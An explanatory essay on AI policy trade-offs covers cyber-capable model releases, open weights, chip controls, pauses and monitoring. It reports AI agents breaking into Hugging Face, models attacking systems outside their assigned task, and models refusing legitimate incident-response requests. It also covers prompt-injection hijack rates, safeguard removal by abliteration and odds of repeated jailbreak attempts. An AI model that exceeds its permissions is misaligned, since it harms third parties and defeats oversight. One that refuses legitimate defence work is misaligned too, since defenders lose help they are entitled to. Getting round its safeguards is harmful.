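The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures and describes a similar trade-off. In "Open Frontier", capable AI is widely available, and many of the harms are hard to contain with security measures. In "Transformation Economy", development is concentrated and security is better, but many people lose their jobs and most of the profits go abroad. The report's own "Take-Off" scenario combines very fast progress with concentrated development, poor security and little cooperation, and misaligned systems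 pose severe risks.

The British "Take-Off" is more centralised than the Take-off scenario that includes open-weight releases, but in both, a race pushes safety aside and the outcome could be terrible. This suggests that fast progress under competitive pressure is more dangerous than centralisation or decentralisation alone.

None of these stories can show which world is more likely to go wrong. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether powerful open-weight models exist and whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or less relevant, and grouped the rest. It left out any future with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because it thought misuse was more useful for policymakers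 to consider. Counting the bad endings would therefore give an unfair picture of decentralised AI.

The choice of endings can also change for editorial reasons. The team first assumed that the arms race would lead to acute conflict, and added the long standoff after experts suggested it. In its original 2023 exercise, the Government Office for Science reduced 32 combinations to 13, and experts then chose the five they considered most diverse and informative. Choosing scenarios this way is sensible for testing a policy against different conditions, but it doesn't identify the most probable future. Neither organisation gives likelihoods.

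### Why a convincing story can still be unlikely

If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵). Barak's hot mess has eight steps as listed here. Even if each had an 80% chance, the full sequence would have only about a 17% chance.

Added detail can nevertheless make a story feel more likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment in which some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than one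 alone. The invasion gave people a reason to imagine the suspension.

An AI scenario becomes less likely with each exact date, company and decision it adds, because all of them have to turn out as described. Readers can miss this because details such as an airport attack or a president's ultimatum make the events easier to picture.

However, 3% is the chance of one particular sequence of events, and others could also lead to a bad outcome. If any of three independent events could complete each step, and each event had a 50% chance, every step would have an 87.5% chance of happening and the five-step chain would have about a 51% chance. The hot mess has some of this flexibility, since several kinds of incident could cause the panic that leads to restrictions on AI models.

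There could also be many separate chains. If 20 unrelated chains each had a 3.1% chance of reaching their end, the chance that at least one would do so is about 47%. If all 20 began with the same step, such as a breakdown in talks between the United States and China, and the remaining steps were independent, the chance would be about 36%. Preventing that first step would stop all 20. This is a good reason to look for steps that appear in many scenarios, even when each scenario is improbable.

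These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has counted the possible chains or measured their steps. Good outcomes can also happen in many ways, so a long list of possible disasters doesn't show that disaster is likely.

Barak thinks it more likely than not that the years after 2030 will be very good for humanity. This is consistent with his worry about a hot mess, which he calls the most likely kind of failure if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly. For example, if a bad outcome had a 30% chance and 60% of bad outcomes were hot messes, the chance of a hot mess would be 18%.

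## When reducing one risk increases another

In Barak's "hot mess" scenario, the US government restricts new AI models after a terrorist attack, and the restriction helps start a secret arms race. On the blog Windows on Theory, he describes much of this problem as a conflict between control and distribution. Control means keeping the strongest models, and knowledge of how to build them, with governments or other trusted parties. Distribution means getting the models to as many people as possible and making public how governments and developers use them.

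People argue for controlling access to AI models mainly because they fear weapons, and for distributing the models widely mainly because they fear concentrated power. If a developer gives a model only to users it has vetted, most criminals can't use it to attack a hospital. But hospitals, small software firms, health ministries in poor countries and courts that oversee the government can't use it to find their own weaknesses unless they have been vetted too. Barak thinks neither extreme would work well, and he is especially wary of measures that reduce competition between developers or reserve the best models for a few.

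### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to make this choice in September 2026. In August, it had said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the level in its safety rules at which a model could cause severe harm through cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had.

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

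Astra's hacking ability was dangerous enough to justify some limit. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one attack it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests by the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

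OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but withheld its most advanced cyber abilities from most users. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the small group of testers who got them first included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the companies. Other approved defenders were to get more access later through Daybreak Blue, one tier of OpenAI's programme for security workers. Paying users could get Astra within days of its release, but with stricter refusals.

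The testers gained time to find flaws in their own systems. The same ability works on other people's systems, so the US government may also have gained a means of attack. OpenAI stood to gain too, since it sells cyber defence and, as Forlini reports, sees those sales as a critical source of revenue. This financial interest doesn't discredit its safety reasons, but OpenAI chose who would benefit, and outsiders couldn't check the choice because they didn't know who was on the list.

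This caution left other defenders with less help. OpenAI had already measured the problem with the previous generation of models, using requests for advanced security work such as getting past a login system. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that a special model for OpenAI's most trusted customers, in the Daybreak Red tier, completed 95.0% of these requests. The ordinary model completed 1.5%, and Daybreak Blue raised this only to 2.0%. A defender could therefore pass OpenAI's checks and still get almost no help with the hardest work. Blue customers may still have been able to do routine defence, because the requests tested closely resembled attacks.

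Refusals can do the most harm during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, but they misclassified its requests as an attack and refused. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. In October, hackers attacked the coding platform OpenCode for two days, according to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which relays an Axios report. Leading models helped at first but began to refuse when the defenders uploaded suspicious code. OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI to continue.

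### What has changed since September

OpenAI has widened access, mainly to organisations it approves. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. Mehraj's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Red customers within weeks. OpenAI gave them the older GPT-5.6 Cyber immediately.

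The gap between the tiers remained large. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them.

More governments now have access to OpenAI's cyber models than in September, but those named are American allies or partners. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, OpenAI says it has supplied the models to NATO, the EU's cyber agency and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support. Local governments, community banks and charities can apply, but OpenAI says the subsidy covers only six months.

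### Releasing the weights

People can run an open-weight model without anyone's approval. A court, for example, could run one on its own computers without asking the developer or the government it oversees. Open-weight models also tend to cost less, which helps small firms and poorer countries.

Attackers get the same freedom to modify open-weight models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes tests of more than 130 models by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit. Unmodified open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. But anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with free tools, a process called abliteration, and every abliterated model failed. The score of one small Meta model fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3.

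The test measured only whether a model gave the answer, so it doesn't show whether a terrorist could have acted on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence that terrorists were using these models. Still, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 collections of files advertised as uncensored or without safeguards, so no government could realistically recall them all.

Open-weight models can also leave their users less secure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on tests in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material a model was processing. Within 15 attempts, they took control of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and of an open-weight model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. These two results are extremes, but a charity that chooses a free model to save money may need to spend some of the savings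 on protecting it.

### Restricting chips

Export controls make it harder for a rival country to train a model, but they don't decide who may use a finished one. Barak thinks they can give the United States some time, but that it should rely more on building up its own computing power, energy supply and talent. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

The delay may be modest. Suppose controls doubled the cost of computing for Chinese developers. If better methods kept cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the controls would delay that ability by about seven and a half months. The delay would be longer if developers couldn't get enough chips at any price.

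Those months could slow the spread of cyberweapons and keep an authoritarian government from dominating AI. But the controls would also leave more of the world's computing power under American control. The licences the United States introduced in November affect data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which could lose investment. China threatened countermeasures, so the controls have probably made cooperation harder.

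### Pausing development

A pause could mean stopping the training of new models, improvements to existing ones, all AI research, or only the research that makes models more capable. It could also mean halting new uses of AI, or even switching off existing models. These options have very different effects. If developers stopped training models but kept selling them, AI could go on replacing workers, and Barak warns that companies might race to win customers before the pause ended.

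He finds the case for a pause most convincing when the pause gives safety research time to catch up. He is less sure that governments would use the time well, since they reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change. AI could look more like climate change if its harms built up gradually and voters disagreed about the cause.

A pause could also protect the leading developers. If one developer is six months ahead and everyone stops for a year, it will still be six months ahead when they restart. If only the leader stops, its rivals can overtake it. A pause would concentrate power most if it stopped public releases but let the leading developers keep improving models for their own use.

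Barak doesn't conclude that every pause concentrates power. He was pleasantly surprised by a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that combines a pause with full openness about research and wide distribution of AI. Inspectors would still need considerable access to make any pause credible.

### The four measures compared

In the table, "evidence" means that someone has observed at least part of the effect. "Argument" means that the entry rests on reasoning.

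| Measure | Power concentration | Economic inequality | Weak international governance | Weapons proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access to the strongest models | Worse: overseers fall behind those they oversee (argument) | Worse: small firms and poor countries wait longer (argument) | Either way: fewer users to monitor, but excluded states lose trust (argument) | Mostly better for some months, though refusals hinder defenders (evidence) |
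| Release open-weight models | Better: no supplier can cut users off (argument) | Better: more people can afford strong AI (argument) | Worse: nobody can recall the copies (evidence) | Worse where attackers gain most, though defenders also benefit (evidence) |
| Control chip exports | Either way: weakens a rival but strengthens the supplier (argument) | Worse between countries (argument) | Worse: the target retaliates and trusts less (evidence) | Better if it delays dangerous models (argument) |
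| Pause development | Either way: stops a leader pulling away, or protects its lead (argument) | Either way: delays job losses and benefits (argument) | Better if states can verify it, worse if they can't (argument) | Better while it lasts (argument) |

Only four of the sixteen entries rest on evidence, and all four concern governance or weapons. The effects on power and inequality would take longer to appear and are harder to measure. This could bias policy towards control, because a government can more easily point to an attack it blocked than to a court that still works.

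### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is a precedent for keeping a dangerous technology in few hands. It recognised only five countries as nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they could share in civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

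In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though alliances and the cost of building a bomb also kept the number down. But more than half a century after the treaty took effect, all five nuclear powers it recognises still have their weapons. Barak cites the treaty to warn that a pause could entrench today's leading AI developers in the same way.

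He accepts that the bargain was worth making for nuclear weapons, but thinks AI is different because it has so many peaceful uses. A country can give up the bomb and still have better hospitals, but if it gives up the strongest AI, it may fall behind in medicine, industry and its own cyber defence. The treaty could separate weapons from power stations by monitoring uranium and plutonium, but the same AI model may find a flaw for a defender and exploit it for an attacker.

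AI is also much easier to copy. Open-weight models have been matching the cyber abilities of closed ones within months, so limits on access can delay the spread of these abilities but are unlikely to hold for decades. This makes controls less likely to provide permanent safety, but it also makes the leaders less likely to become permanently entrenched while development continues. A universal pause would remove this competitive pressure on the leaders.

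The treaty's bargain is still a useful model. Countries without leading developers might accept limits more readily if they had a guaranteed right to use strong models for health and defence. OpenAI's arrangements with NATO and the EU offer some of this access, but as far as its announcement shows, that access depends on the company's choices, not on a legal right.

### How wide access should be

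In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues for wide access to advanced cyber abilities. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so he thinks defenders have more to gain. He also expects serious attackers to use open-weight models rather than closed ones, where the developer can watch them.

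Saxe's last point is a strong objection to strict limits on closed models, because those limits may mainly affect people who obey the rules. The objection is less convincing while closed models remain clearly better. He supports his view that defenders have more to gain by noting that attackers had not transformed their operations with AI that can trick people, although it had been widely available for a few years. He wrote this in July, before GLM-5.3 gave everyone much stronger tools for exploiting flaws. He also wants American developers to release more open-weight models, because he thinks abandoning that market would be very risky.

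Barak makes a related case for monitoring. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but trying is much more dangerous if the request could expose the whole operation.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests. Someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent and nothing else stopped them. But if each attempt also had a 20% chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of exposure by the tenth would be about 89%.

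Monitoring has already caught some misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company could do this because Claude runs on systems it oversees. But this kind of monitoring reduces privacy, since a developer can only investigate conversations it keeps. Barak suggests that AI monitors could read these conversations under strict rules that bar human access and firmly limit how long the data is kept. Users would have to trust the company and the government to follow those rules.

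The best argument for starting with narrow access is that a developer can widen access later but can't take back an open-weight release. This justifies a delay while defenders fix the worst flaws, but not an indefinite one, and a developer that earns money from exclusive access may be slow to widen it. For cyber abilities, giving a broad group of defenders a short head start before allowing wide access to closed, monitored models seems a better default than either extreme. The case for restricting the most dangerous help for longer is stronger in biology, where a fix can't reach everyone quickly.

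### Measures that could ease the conflict

Stronger defences ease this trade-off most directly, because wide access is less dangerous when attacks do less harm. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as serious. The EU's cyber agency and its partners reviewed 27 software projects with several leading models, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. So these tools can find real flaws without overwhelming maintainers with false alarms.

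Finding flaws is becoming fairly cheap. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* passes on a report that OpenAI's search of Linux, a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million and covered 948 flaws, or about $1,300 each. Having people check each flaw may cost more. OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. If each took two days to check, checking them all would take 608 days of skilled work.

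Biological defences are easy to cut, because governments have to pay for them in years when nothing happens. Defences can also create dependence. A town that relies on AI for its security could be vulnerable when a six-month subsidy for it ends.

Barak recommends narrow restrictions tied to measured abilities, which would leave most uses of a model open. These restrictions require expensive tests and can delay a release by weeks, as happened with Astra. They also depend on telling attackers from defenders. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for security help and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly stops 2% of the others would block 90 attackers and 1,998 legitimate users.

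Tests can also give conflicting results. OpenAI tested whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Yet in AISI's simulation, an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The versions and conditions differed, so both results could be correct, but a rule based on either test alone could give false confidence. Outside testers should therefore help decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, particularly when the developer wants to sell it.

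Public reporting on the models developers use internally would make a secret lead harder to build. A company could publish how capable its best internal model is, what work it does and whether it has exceeded its permissions. Barak considers training a model's successor and national security among the riskiest uses of AI, partly because failures in closed settings can go unnoticed. Reporting costs relatively little money, but it could reveal useful methods to competitors or alarm a rival government and make it race harder. Reports can also omit problems the company doesn't know about. According to Forlini, OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only about a week after it happened.

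Sharing the gains widely would reduce inequality, and it could also prevent the backlash that begins Barak's "hot mess" scenario. He expects any very large economic effect of AI to come with enough growth to pay for a bigger safety net. That growth would make sharing much easier, but AI could eliminate many jobs without producing it, and governments would then need to raise taxes or borrow more.

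Money alone wouldn't settle the conflict over control, because a small group could pay everyone generously and still decide which models they may use. A public right to use strong AI would deal with that problem more directly, with an independent body to hear appeals from people a developer refuses. That body would need staff who could judge a request quickly, since a hospital under attack can't wait a month for a hearing.
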